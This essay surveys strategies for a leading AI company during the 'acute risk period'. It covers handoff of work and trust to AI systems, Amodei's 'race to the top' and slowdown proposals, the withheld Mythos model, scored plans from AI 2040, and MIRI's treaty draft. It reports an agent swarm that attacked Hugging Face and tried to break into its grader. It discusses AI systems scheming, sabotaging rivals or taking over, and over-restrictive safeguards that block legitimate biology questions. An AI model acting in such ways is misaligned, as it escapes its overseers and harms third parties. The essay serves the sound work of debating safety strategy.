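Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, wrote a checklist in 2024 of what he personally thinks a company in Anthropic's position has to accomplish. In the first chapter, the company stays near the frontier and makes sure that the earliest AI able to do any remote job, including AI research, will be harmless even if it tries to do damage. In the second, that AI does most of the safety research, and by the end the company must have completely solved alignment or something almost as hard, such as corrigibility. The third begins with AI that is better than people at almost everything, and Bowman expects governments to be making most of the important decisions by then.

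Unlike the roadmap, Bowman's checklist has no long pause before that third chapter. In a reply, Greenblatt argued that the company should plan to wait at least five years after it could build AI that matches the best human experts before building AI much smarter than them. Another commenter asked how this would work once a second company reached the same level. Greenblatt answered that the US government and its allies would have to enforce the limit. He saw no plausible way for a private company to do it without some government involvement, short of committing serious crimes. On that view, even the most careful company can only help prepare for Plan A or B.

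In 2023, Holden Karnofsky, who has written widely on AI risk, proposed a playbook rather than a plan. Its four plays are alignment research, safety standards with monitoring, a successful and careful AI company, and strong information security. The more fully each one works, the more it helps, and none depends on the others. A careful company with a lead of several months could have its AI do huge amounts of alignment research, or produce convincing demonstrations of danger if the research failed. It could also earn good money without speeding up the race much, by never releasing anything more advanced than its competitors already had.

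Karnofsky disclosed that his wife was Anthropic's president and owned shares in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also conceded that outsiders have no sure way to tell whether a company's leaders would use a lead for safety. Until AI becomes dangerous enough to threaten everyone, the leaders can argue that they must move fast now to have influence later. A company will sometimes stop after an incident, as OpenAI did in September, but Plan C requires leaders to stop before any incident and stay stopped for months, when continuing looks most profitable.

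### What a handoff has to achieve

After the handoff, AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, dealing with outside threats and choosing the strategy. Redwood Research sets two main conditions for this to go well. The systems must not be scheming, and they must do good work on questions where nobody can check the answer, such as whether a new alignment method will still work in a much smarter system.

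The first AI doesn't have to be perfect. The hope is that a good enough one will make its successor wiser and more trustworthy, and that each successor will do the same for the next. Greenblatt calls the set of starting points from which this works the *Basin of Good Deference*. He is fairly confident that something like it exists but unsure how hard it is to reach. The systems should stay corrigible to some group of people, so that humans still decide how the world is governed in the long run.

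Keeping each generation of AI systems trustworthy takes extra effort and time that a less careful rival doesn't spend, so the AI systems need a lead too. They can try to extend it through agreements, new policy or sabotage, but if keeping their successors aligned always takes more time than they can gain, they will have to fall behind or take bigger risks.

Clymer distinguishes between asking one AI to finish the whole job of creating safe superintelligence, asking it only to pass the job to a better successor, and asking it only to advise on whether it should be trusted with either. Even with the last request, which looks the most modest, the company would be relying on the AI's judgement about its own reliability.

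A company can also give up control without noticing. In *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026), Kokotajlo distinguishes handing over trust from handing over decisions. People have handed over trust once they could no longer stop the AI if it turned against them, even if they still give the orders. In one ending of his group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, this happens around September 2027, and executives and politicians keep arguing about what to do for months afterwards. Greenblatt and Larsen expect companies to do something similar in practice, scaling past the danger point while telling themselves that people are still in the loop. They think deliberately choosing when to hand over trust would be safer.

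Even a successful handoff doesn't end the acute risk period, because the company's rivals still exist. Greenblatt and Larsen describe four ways the AI systems might then end it.

- They find an alignment method so cheap that competitors adopt it.
- They stay ahead of everyone, through an explosion in software and then perhaps in physical technology.
- They help bring in regulation that stops the other projects or makes them use the safe methods.
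- They stop competitors by sabotage, or by taking over the world.

If the method takes little extra work or computing power, the danger could end with many aligned systems and no dominant company, which is the best of these results. If it takes a lot, the company has the same choices as before: staying ahead of everyone for good, which means gaining a decisive strategic advantage; regulation, which needs governments; or sabotage that works against everyone, which would be a pivotal act with AI systems choosing the moment. Plan C postpones the question of how to stop the other projects until the company has better advisers, which helps a lot if the advisers are honest.

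### Does the plan only move the problem?

Mowshowitz compared Bowman's checklist to the business plan of the Underpants Gnomes in *South Park*, a plan whose three steps are collecting underpants, a question mark, and profit. In his version, the second step is having AI systems do the company's alignment work. The company must align an AI before it can trust that AI to align its successors, and that may be most of the difficulty.

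*We need breadth first AI safety plans* rates Google's safety plan of April 2025 as the best from any leading company, and lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. If each had an independent 90 per cent chance, the plan would have about a 43 per cent chance of working. Part of the plan is more robust because it could succeed if either the first AI that helps with alignment can itself be aligned or its misalignment is easy to spot. A company that relied on a handoff alone would have fewer alternatives.

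Anthropic's alignment researchers share some of this worry. They wrote in 2025 that the field is unlikely to understand alignment well enough in time, and even less likely to know whether it has succeeded. That is a serious problem for a plan whose most important step is deciding that an AI is safe to trust.

Greenblatt answers that a company only has to align an AI about as capable as a top human expert, rather than a superintelligence. Such an AI is easier to supervise and less able to deceive its makers, and it might work more than 30 times as fast as a person. This improves on trying to align a superintelligence directly, so the charge that the plan only moves the problem goes too far. But Yudkowsky's objection about the first critical try still applies at the handoff, because a smaller jump in ability makes a bad surprise less likely without ruling it out.

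In a reply to *Types of Handoff to AIs*, Greenblatt accepted that it may be right to give up control while there is still a serious chance that the AI is scheming, if the alternatives are worse. They will often look worse to a company whose nearest rival is a month behind. In their roadmap, he and Larsen concede that under Plan C "arguably the most likely outcome" is that misaligned AI takes over. That is hard to reconcile with his 2025 estimates, which gave even the ten people at an unwilling company a slightly better than even chance of avoiding takeover.

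## Leading in order to set the rules for others

A company following Plan C works on its own AI and deals with its rivals later. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks a company can change how its rivals build AI long before then, without disabling any of them. To do this, it has to build carefully and still succeed, which puts pressure on the others to do the same. He calls this the "race to the top" and says the idea led to Anthropic's founding.

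### How good practice is supposed to spread

In this strategy, one company shows that a careful practice is possible, and people outside the company then put pressure on other companies to adopt it. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, denies that this means hurrying to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect. Rivals can also copy the safety methods Anthropic publishes, and its published risk analyses give the public more information for judging the industry.

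Lawmakers can require other companies to do what one company has shown to be practical. In October 2026, Amodei answered criticism from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI by listing sacrifices Anthropic had made for safety. He wrote that Anthropic had played a key role in SB 53, California's AI safety law, and had argued for a stronger version when AI regulation was very unpopular. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reprints the reply.

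Rivals sometimes follow a leading company's example. When Amodei promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, Altman said OpenAI would do so too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, reports that OpenAI also supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would make companies submit new models to independent evaluators. But OpenAI had reasons to change apart from Anthropic's example, since its own agents had attacked another company in July.

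Customers can also push companies toward weaker safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards against bioweapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them, and Amodei says competitors sometimes win business by being more permissive. He accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, and he has no measurement of which effect is stronger. His evidence that competition raises standards comes mostly from what he has seen while recruiting. Mowshowitz worries that some candidates cite a particular practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters.

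### Earlier promises to stop racing

Before Amodei co-founded Anthropic, he worked at OpenAI, where he defended a different approach to a lead. OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. OpenAI said it made the promise because it feared a late race that left no time for safety precautions.

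Suppose Company A is three months ahead of Company B and nine months ahead of Company C. If B stops competing, A's lead over its nearest rival grows from three months to nine, and A can spend the extra six on safety. B's researchers and chips can help with the work. A can gain this time without anyone disabling a competitor or A building anything dangerous.

According to New Yorker reporting by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16*, Amodei gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands with preserving the clause at the top, and Altman agreed. Then, as OpenAI was closing a deal with Microsoft, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he recalled. Altman says he doesn't remember the confrontation that followed. Amodei left with several colleagues in 2020 to found Anthropic.

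OpenAI still had the charter on its website in June 2026, but its new operating principles don't mention stepping aside (Euronews, 2026). Altman (2026) comes closest in *Our principles*, where he expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but OpenAI could do that while still competing.

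Even if OpenAI meant to keep its promise to stop for a rival, doing so would be hard. OpenAI would have to decide, against its own commercial interest, that the rival was close to AGI, shared OpenAI's values, and was careful enough. In November OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories held to comparable standards, and without that knowledge it couldn't tell when to stop.

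Hassabis's plan for a merged laboratory, which Altman described to his staff, would have avoided the race rather than ending it at a late stage. OpenAI's origins help explain why that didn't happen. According to The New Yorker, Altman persuaded Elon Musk to fund OpenAI partly by arguing that Google, which owned Hassabis's laboratory, shouldn't be the company to build AGI. The founders feared an "AGI dictatorship". A single careful project reduces racing only if everyone else trusts the people running it, and OpenAI's founders lacked that trust and started a competitor.

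### A lead spent on defence

In 2026 Anthropic had a chance to show how a company can use a lead for something other than sales. In February it had the first of its Mythos-class models, which were far better than earlier ones at finding and exploiting software flaws. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but didn't release it to the public. *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing* (Romero, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the model had already found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

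Attackers and defenders both start by finding a flaw in software. Attackers then write a program that exploits it, while defenders write a patch and get people to install it. So a model that can find flaws, like Mythos, helps whoever has it first. Anthropic gave it to defenders through Project Glasswing, a coalition that includes Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. By May a few dozen organisations were testing it, according to Mint's *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*.

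Some people suspected a marketing stunt, since OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and it turned out to be harmless. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos*, thought this unlikely because the largest technology and security firms were cooperating, and an exaggeration would have backfired quickly. He also pointed out that Anthropic could have used the flaws itself: "Great power was on offer, and that power was refused." A company that could break into nearly all of the world's important software was still far from a decisive strategic advantage, but closer than any company was previously known to have been.

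Anthropic made a Mythos-class model generally available on 9 June as Fable 5. *Kayfable* (Romero, 2026) describes its guardrails, which sent questions about cybersecurity, biology and AI research to a weaker model. Amodei says many companies secured their systems before models this capable became widely available, but he gave no count of the flaws they fixed, so it is hard to say how much safer the delay made anyone. The restriction on Mythos also had a small lapse in April, when users from an online forum gained access.

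Amodei wrote that releasing Mythos immediately would have made more economic sense, and that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The loss was mostly commercial, because Anthropic's staff could use Mythos throughout and holding back a release doesn't by itself slow research on the next model. The case is therefore good evidence that a company will give up sales for safety, but weak evidence that it will give up research progress.

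The head start was also short. In *I take responsibility*, Constantin (2026) reports that in October Anthropic said a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. That was about eight months after Anthropic first had such a model and six months after the announcement. Defenders can do a lot in six months because a patched flaw stays patched. Defending against other dangers would take longer. For example, Altman's principles call for countermeasures that work against any new pathogen, which can't be distributed as quickly as software updates.

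### Why Amodei now wants everyone to slow down

In an earlier essay, Amodei called stopping or even substantially slowing AI untenable because authoritarian states would carry on. By September he was asking for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for changing his mind.

The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. The agents sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei thinks an equally misaligned swarm with more ability could have been catastrophic. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a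 persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He still thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and attack, so he thinks researchers can now learn from studying them, and an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Greenblatt and Larsen delay the pause in their plan until the handoff level for a similar reason.

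But one company can't secure an extra year or two by itself. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei said in November that the leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. Greenblatt's table puts an extra year or two under Plan B, in which the US government secures the time. Amodei therefore wants companies in democratic countries to agree, with the government's help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He then wants democratic governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He argues that if everyone slows together, nobody has to give up a commercial advantage and the United States keeps its lead.

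Amodei's November essay turns this into five principles for a law covering only the most advanced developers. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes them in detail.

- **Risk assessment.** Companies would assess a new model's risks when they start training it and when they first use it internally, as well as before release. They would also report serious incidents.
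- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every leading company would have to give outside evaluators access like an employee's.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
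- **Pacing.** Regulators could block the training or deployment of models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, but leaves the thresholds to an agency.

The speed limit matters most if AI systems are improving each other quickly. If each new model must wait 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next, there can be only four to six large steps a year, however fast the research goes. Anthropic is trying a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would allow 26 steps a year. This gives its staff time to study a new model before it helps to build its successor, but hardly limits the pace. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

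In September Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, made much the same complaint as Zuckerberg and Huang, that such rules could help the leading laboratories keep their lead. Anthropic's leaked draft bill gave his complaint some support, since it would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz wasn't sure it was better than passing nothing. By the end of November Amodei was saying that a federal law should mostly set minimum standards that states can exceed, and that obeying it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. The argument in October may have changed his mind or only made him state his view more clearly, but outside critics pushed him to address the question.

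### Two races at once

Anthropic has to build some of the most capable AI in the world to influence the rules for other companies, and those companies respond to its capabilities as well as its safety practices. In his review of the November essay, Mowshowitz says Anthropic is racing to superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, drawing its rivals into both races. He thinks even Anthropic's "top" is badly inadequate, so the race to the top doesn't justify the race to superintelligence.

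A hypothetical example shows when it would be worth giving up time for a larger share of safety research. Suppose that without Anthropic the industry would reach dangerous AI in 48 months and spend 5 per cent of its research on safety, which equals 2.4 months of the whole industry's effort. Suppose that Anthropic's presence shortens the time to 36 months but raises the share to 10 per cent, which equals 3.6 months. Anthropic has then done good, as it would have with any share above about 6.7 per cent. But if making AI safe takes 12 months of the industry's effort, both paths fail, and Anthropic has made the failure come a year sooner. Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about how much work is needed.

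Amodei had already conceded that being ahead speeds up the whole field. He argues that Anthropic has managed this tension imperfectly but well, giving up revenue and large parts of its lead when its mission required it. Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic sacrificed a lot in many of those choices, but he thinks other considerations forced it to make several of them.

Amodei also concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Anthropic said in the autumn that "you can't do safety from second place", one of the statements Calvin objected to, and Amodei agreed that it could have been handled better. If second place works nearly as well, a careful company could have most of the influence while speeding up AI development less. Amodei says he has repeatedly learned that the effect is much stronger at the frontier, but a company can be at the frontier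 without being first.

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and partly because he wants AI's benefits and believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or how he would notice that he was wrong. He also wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be good if every country joined it, which would separate Amodei's worry about China from his other reasons for rejecting one.

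### Lower danger or none

If the kind of pressure Anthropic exerts halved the risk at each of the five less careful companies in the earlier example, humanity's chance of survival would rise from about 32 per cent to about 58 per cent. If four of them became as careful as the leader and the fifth did not change, the chance would be about 72 per cent, and the fifth company would account for most of the remaining risk. Either improvement would be worth having, but the acute risk period would still be under way.

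The company most likely to ignore the pressure is one that doesn't need safety-minded recruits or customers, and a good example won't change its behaviour. Amodei also argues that self-regulation isn't enough, because a single company that doesn't comply could endanger the public. He wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine. In the example, a law that stopped the fifth company would raise the chance of survival to about 90 per cent. But the government would be stopping that company, while the leading company would show that the safeguards work and argue for the law.

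An American law also wouldn't cover companies like the maker of GLM-5.3. Amodei would keep advanced chips from China while seeking an agreement with it. So far, the White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The two governments could use a hotline to warn each other if they lost control of a system, but it wouldn't prevent either from building another.

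## The case for leaving no company in this role

Many people who think advanced AI could kill everyone don't want a company to be responsible for ending the danger. Some want governments to agree to stop the AI race. Others want AI spread among so many companies and countries that nobody can dominate the rest. Those who want an agreement argue mainly that a company can't delay the danger for long enough.

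### Months of lead, years of work

Amodei published his five principles on 30 November 2026, and the AI Futures Project replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but reads Amodei as saying that the United States could make the risk very small mostly by itself. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower progress, because he doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI does much of the work. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so China has to slow down too.

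Amodei's own measures would gain much less time. Lifland's group modelled the 60-to-90-day wait before a company may use a new model for AI research, generously assuming that the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. The wait delayed fully automated AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's trial wait of 14 days would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks respectively if the company kept to it throughout. The six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run would gain two or three days, because the rest of the research carries on. These figures are medians of wide ranges, and Lifland thinks the estimate of two or three days is slightly too low.

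People in the industry don't expect a leading company to do much better. Kokotajlo once asked an audience of about 100, some 40 of them from leading AI companies, how far ahead a company would be when it had fully automated its own research, and how much of that lead it would give up for safety. Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026) reports that the typical answers were about three months and a third of the lead, or about one month given up for safety. This was only a show of hands, but the answers don't suggest that a company would stop for a year.

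Greenblatt estimates that a month of lead would probably be enough. This is consistent with Lifland's view because Greenblatt's month begins after a successful handoff, while Lifland also counts the work of making AI trustworthy enough for one.

Lifland wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious. Negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international deal. He would restart development only if that failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless. He would then go as slowly as possible without losing to China, and try to slow China down as well.

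### How *AI 2040* ranks the plans

The AI Futures Project's July scenario centers on a choice the United States faces in 2029. Plan B involves sabotaging Chinese AI projects to lengthen the American lead. Plan C+ uses domestic regulation to slow American companies, while under Plan C the leading company slows down by itself. Lifland scored the plans in a supplement, and Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) gives the figures. "Takeoff" here means the time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over the world.

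| Plan | Takeoff | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: slowdown agreed with China | 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: leading company slows down | 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D: race | 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

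The last column gives the range across five of the authors, and the other columns give Lifland's medians. Compared with a race, Plan C lengthens the takeoff by only about a month, while Plan A lengthens it by five years. Lifland expects Plan A to allow a million researcher-years of safety work, versus 200 in a race.

He says he is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The estimators also wrote Plan A, which is a reason to discount their numbers a little. They disagree most about Plan C, the plan that depends on a company. In that scenario, Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 70 per cent, and Greenblatt puts it at about 20. Anyone who accepts Greenblatt's figure would expect much less benefit from a treaty, though the roadmap he wrote with Larsen gives a gloomier view of Plan C.

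In the Plan A scenario, owners of large data centres declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other's sites. All new training stops for a time while people go on using existing models. Research resumes from 2030, but developers have to make almost all of it public, so dozens of companies catch up with the leaders and no company has a lead worth using. This is deliberate. Plan A argues that even if the winner of an AI race aligned its AI, "a tiny group of people, or possibly just a single individual" would control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months.

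The deal also has to account for a possible breakdown. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that if the agreement collapsed, each could destroy the other's data centres and lose its own. The idea copies nuclear deterrence, with data centres as the targets.

The paper also discusses Plan S, an indefinite halt, and argues that it might be better than Plan A. It doesn't recommend Plan S, on the grounds that the halt would probably collapse within about a decade. Until then, alignment researchers would have only frozen, weaker systems to study, so the race would restart with less safety work done.

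### How MIRI came to ask for a halt

MIRI, whose researchers made the idea of a pivotal act famous, has published the most detailed defence of the halt. From mid-2023 the institute moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rates the risks of each.

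| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Permanent bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then a global halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private companies, little government | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are Barnett and Scher's judgements. The US national project comes closest to a pivotal act, because one country races ahead, turns its AI into a decisive advantage and controls development everywhere else. They call that path unacceptably dangerous. They had also seen no credible account of how the present arrangement, with private companies in charge, could stay stable. They think even people who doubt the danger should want an "off switch", the legal and technical machinery for stopping AI development on demand.

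MIRI's governance team then drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the number of calculations, or FLOP, used to train a model. Training runs above 10^24 FLOP would be banned, those between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a powerful Nvidia chip, outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

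The coalition would also ban research that makes AI training more efficient. Scher and colleagues dislike this but see no way to avoid it. The number of calculations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of about three each year. The ban on training runs starts at 10^24 calculations, 100 times the level below which runs are unmonitored. After a little over four years, a developer could therefore match today's 10^24 run with an unmonitored one. A single breakthrough could shorten that time. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, equalled roughly two years of ordinary progress.

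MIRI kept most of the reasoning behind the pivotal act. Its researchers still think that developers aren't on track to align a superintelligence before building one, and that one careless project anywhere endangers everybody. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both the US and China might last a couple of years before someone else did. Their plan also still involves coercion. If a country refused to stop, members would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could go on to disrupt its projects by other means.

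Scher and colleagues dropped the belief that the enforcer must be a single project with a powerful AI. Advanced training takes thousands of specialised chips, so intelligence agencies and inspectors could find them by existing methods. They also expect governments to act once their leaders understand the risk, whereas Yudkowsky did not expect this. Bensinger, who in 2022 gave a pivotal process only a small chance of being what saves the world, commented on an early version of their draft.

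MIRI's shift from a pivotal act to a treaty is smaller than it looks, because Yudkowsky never claimed that a company could build an AI safe enough to carry out a pivotal act. On MIRI's premises, a pivotal act requires a technical solution that nobody has, while a treaty requires politicians to change their minds. But a treaty that halts AI development also has a technical weakness, since counting chips will no longer work as a way to enforce it if someone finds a way to build dangerous AI on ordinary computers.

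MIRI and the AI Futures Project disagree about what to do with the time. MIRI's Nate Soares, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doubts that Plan A would work as written, because he thinks people working with AI on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers. He thinks the plan might still produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to a full halt.

### Spreading the power out

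Other critics worry mainly about any company winning the race, whichever one it is. Altman himself has raised this kind of objection to a single dominant firm. If many developers have comparable AI, none of them can force the rest to obey, and each has a reason to expose the others' mistakes. Public research strengthens this check because rivals can see how a company trained its model and are more likely to notice a hidden loyalty to its owner. Public research also gives many defenders good AI, which they can use to help hospitals and water companies as Project Glasswing helped large technology firms.

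CFG, a European think tank, argues that open-weight models, which anyone can download, prevent power from concentrating but create a need for strong defences against misuse. In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the best-known case for such defences, under the name defensive acceleration.

Barnett and Scher answer that some weapons, such as biological ones, are much easier to make than to stop. Scher and colleagues add that defences can arrive too late even where they would eventually win. Suppose AI brings twenty new means of attack, and defenders have a 95 per cent chance of being ready for each in time. If the chances are independent, they have only a 36 per cent chance of being ready for all twenty. Defenders can improve those odds with general measures such as clean indoor air, which would stop many airborne diseases at once. But they have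 to name the measures and say who will install them before the attacks begin.

Having many developers is also a better check on ambitious people than on misaligned AI. If they all train their systems in similar ways, the systems may share a flaw that none of them will report. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes that aligned AI, with the help of monitoring, can stay ahead of misaligned AI and keep it too weak to endanger the world. According to Mowshowitz's *Being Against Handoverism*, Barak thinks people would quickly lose control on the present path. His approach needs a limit on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one. So the case for many developers also depends on an agreement, unless alignment turns out to be easy.

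The agreement would itself concentrate power. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse a system that tracks chips and researchers, but they compare this with private development, in which perhaps one to ten people would control a superintelligence. *AI 2040* proposes to reduce the danger by publishing research and leaving many companies in business, but MIRI's draft would forbid much of that research.

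### The missing political will

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His critics largely support him on feasibility. Plan A puts its own chance of happening at 15 per cent at most, and Scher and colleagues admit that the will for their treaty doesn't exist. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compared Plan A to a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. Even a signed treaty may not last. The START nuclear agreements between the United States and Russia held for decades but had lapsed by 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal barely lasted two years.

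When people say America or China would never agree, Mowshowitz replies, "Not with that attitude." He adds that the American government's response to Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. In August the AI Futures Project suggested an easier start, in which domestic rules might come first and grow into an international deal. Slowing American companies would also slow China, which would have fewer advanced models to copy.

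A company, by contrast, needs nobody's permission to begin. If no deal comes, a careful leader that slows down is better than a race, by 40 per cent to 25 on Lifland's figures. On the same figures, moving one percentage point of probability from a race to Plan A does as much good as moving three points from a race to Plan C. Someone who finds companies more than three times as easy to influence as governments can therefore reasonably work on companies, as Greenblatt advised in 2025 before he helped write Plan A. This reasoning supports preparing a company to act well if governments fail, but it is a poor argument for racing to be first, because racing makes Plan A harder to reach.

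A defender of the company could still object that Lifland's pause would use up the American lead during the talks. In the worst case, the talks would then fail and the world would get a Plan D race. If failure does lead to Plan D, the pause is better than a company that really would carry out Plan C only if its chance of producing Plan A is above about 32 per cent, because 0.32 × 72 + 0.68 × 25 is about 40. People who want a pause first would have to show that a deal is that likely once America has stopped. That depends partly on whether the US government would admit Chinese inspectors to American data centres. In the *AI 2040* branch where the leading company slows down alone, the talks fail because the government refuses to admit them.

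The company's defenders have to show that it would carry out Plan C. If it would race instead, the risk without a pause is already 25 per cent, and on these figures any chance of a deal justifies pausing.

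## How large a lead is and how long it lasts

Even a company certain to carry out Plan C could hold back only until a rival caught up. How long that takes depends on how far ahead the company is and how fast its rivals are moving, and people outside the companies have trouble measuring either.

### Measuring the gap

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines the results of dozens of tests into one score for each model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130 in June 2024, and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025.

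The index can be used to measure how long each model stays in first place. GPT-4 held first place for about a year, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. The Decoder reports that the top model has changed 17 times since then, with a median stay of about seven weeks. OpenAI's o1 stayed longest in that period, at just over three months. But a model's time in first place isn't the same as a company's lead. A company can lose first place for a few weeks only because it hasn't released its next model yet, or hold it while a rival is practically level.

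Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps from four months to 14. For example, OpenAI's o3 scored about 147 in April 2025, and eight months later DeepSeek's V3.2 scored about 145. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have been closer this year, with the best of them trailing the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points. Open-weight models matter for these plans because once one is dangerous, the leading company has to worry about everyone who can download it.

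Amodei wrote in his November essay that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also wrote that they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, as WPXI reports. He had a reason to make the gaps sound short, because he was explaining why a six-week delay was "substantial". But he is also one of the few people who know how good Anthropic's unreleased models are.

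All these figures are rough. Epoch's range is 144 to 149 for o3 and 141 to 147 for V3.2, so the two models may be equally good. Its range for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max is 140 to 153. The top score rose from 130 to 154 between June 2024 and November 2025, or about 1.4 points a month, so Qwen3-Max's range covers more than nine months of progress.

### What public scores miss

Epoch dates a model from its public release. American companies often use their best models internally for months before that, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore adds two months to Epoch's average, which makes the American lead about nine months. That fits Amodei's range and is close to the eight months GLM-5.3 took to nearly match Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

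Anthropic kept its first Mythos-class model from the public for about four months. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three later models that were still unreleased in early November. Anthropic finished training them in July, in August or September, and in September or October.

Among American companies these delays partly cancel out. If Company A keeps each model to itself for three months and Company B for one, public scores understate A's lead by two months. If A's real lead is one month, B appears to be a month ahead. This makes it hard for the companies to know who is leading, since each knows only its own unreleased models.

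A company also gets more out of a model than its customers do. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, estimates that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times the computing power that outsiders use. Even if two companies' models score the same, the company with more chips to run its model may be well ahead.

### How much waiting a lead allows

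Let *L* be the lead in months, measured at the rival's current pace, and let *r* be how many times faster the rival goes while the leader waits. The rival then catches up after

*T* = *L* / *r*

months. With a lead of six months against rivals who double their pace, the leader has three months. The table gives *T* for three leads, assuming the leader stops completely.

| Lead | Rival at half pace | Rival at the same pace | Rival at double pace |
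|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months (nearest American rival, on Amodei's "few months") | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 7 months (China, on public releases) | 14 | 7 | 3.5 |
| 9 months (China, counting unreleased models) | 18 | 9 | 4.5 |

A company can also slow down without stopping. If it continues at a fraction *p* of its old pace, the gap closes at *r* − *p*, and *T* = *L* / (*r* − *p*). At half speed, a company with a six-month lead would have 12 months before rivals caught up if they kept their old pace, and four months if they had doubled it.

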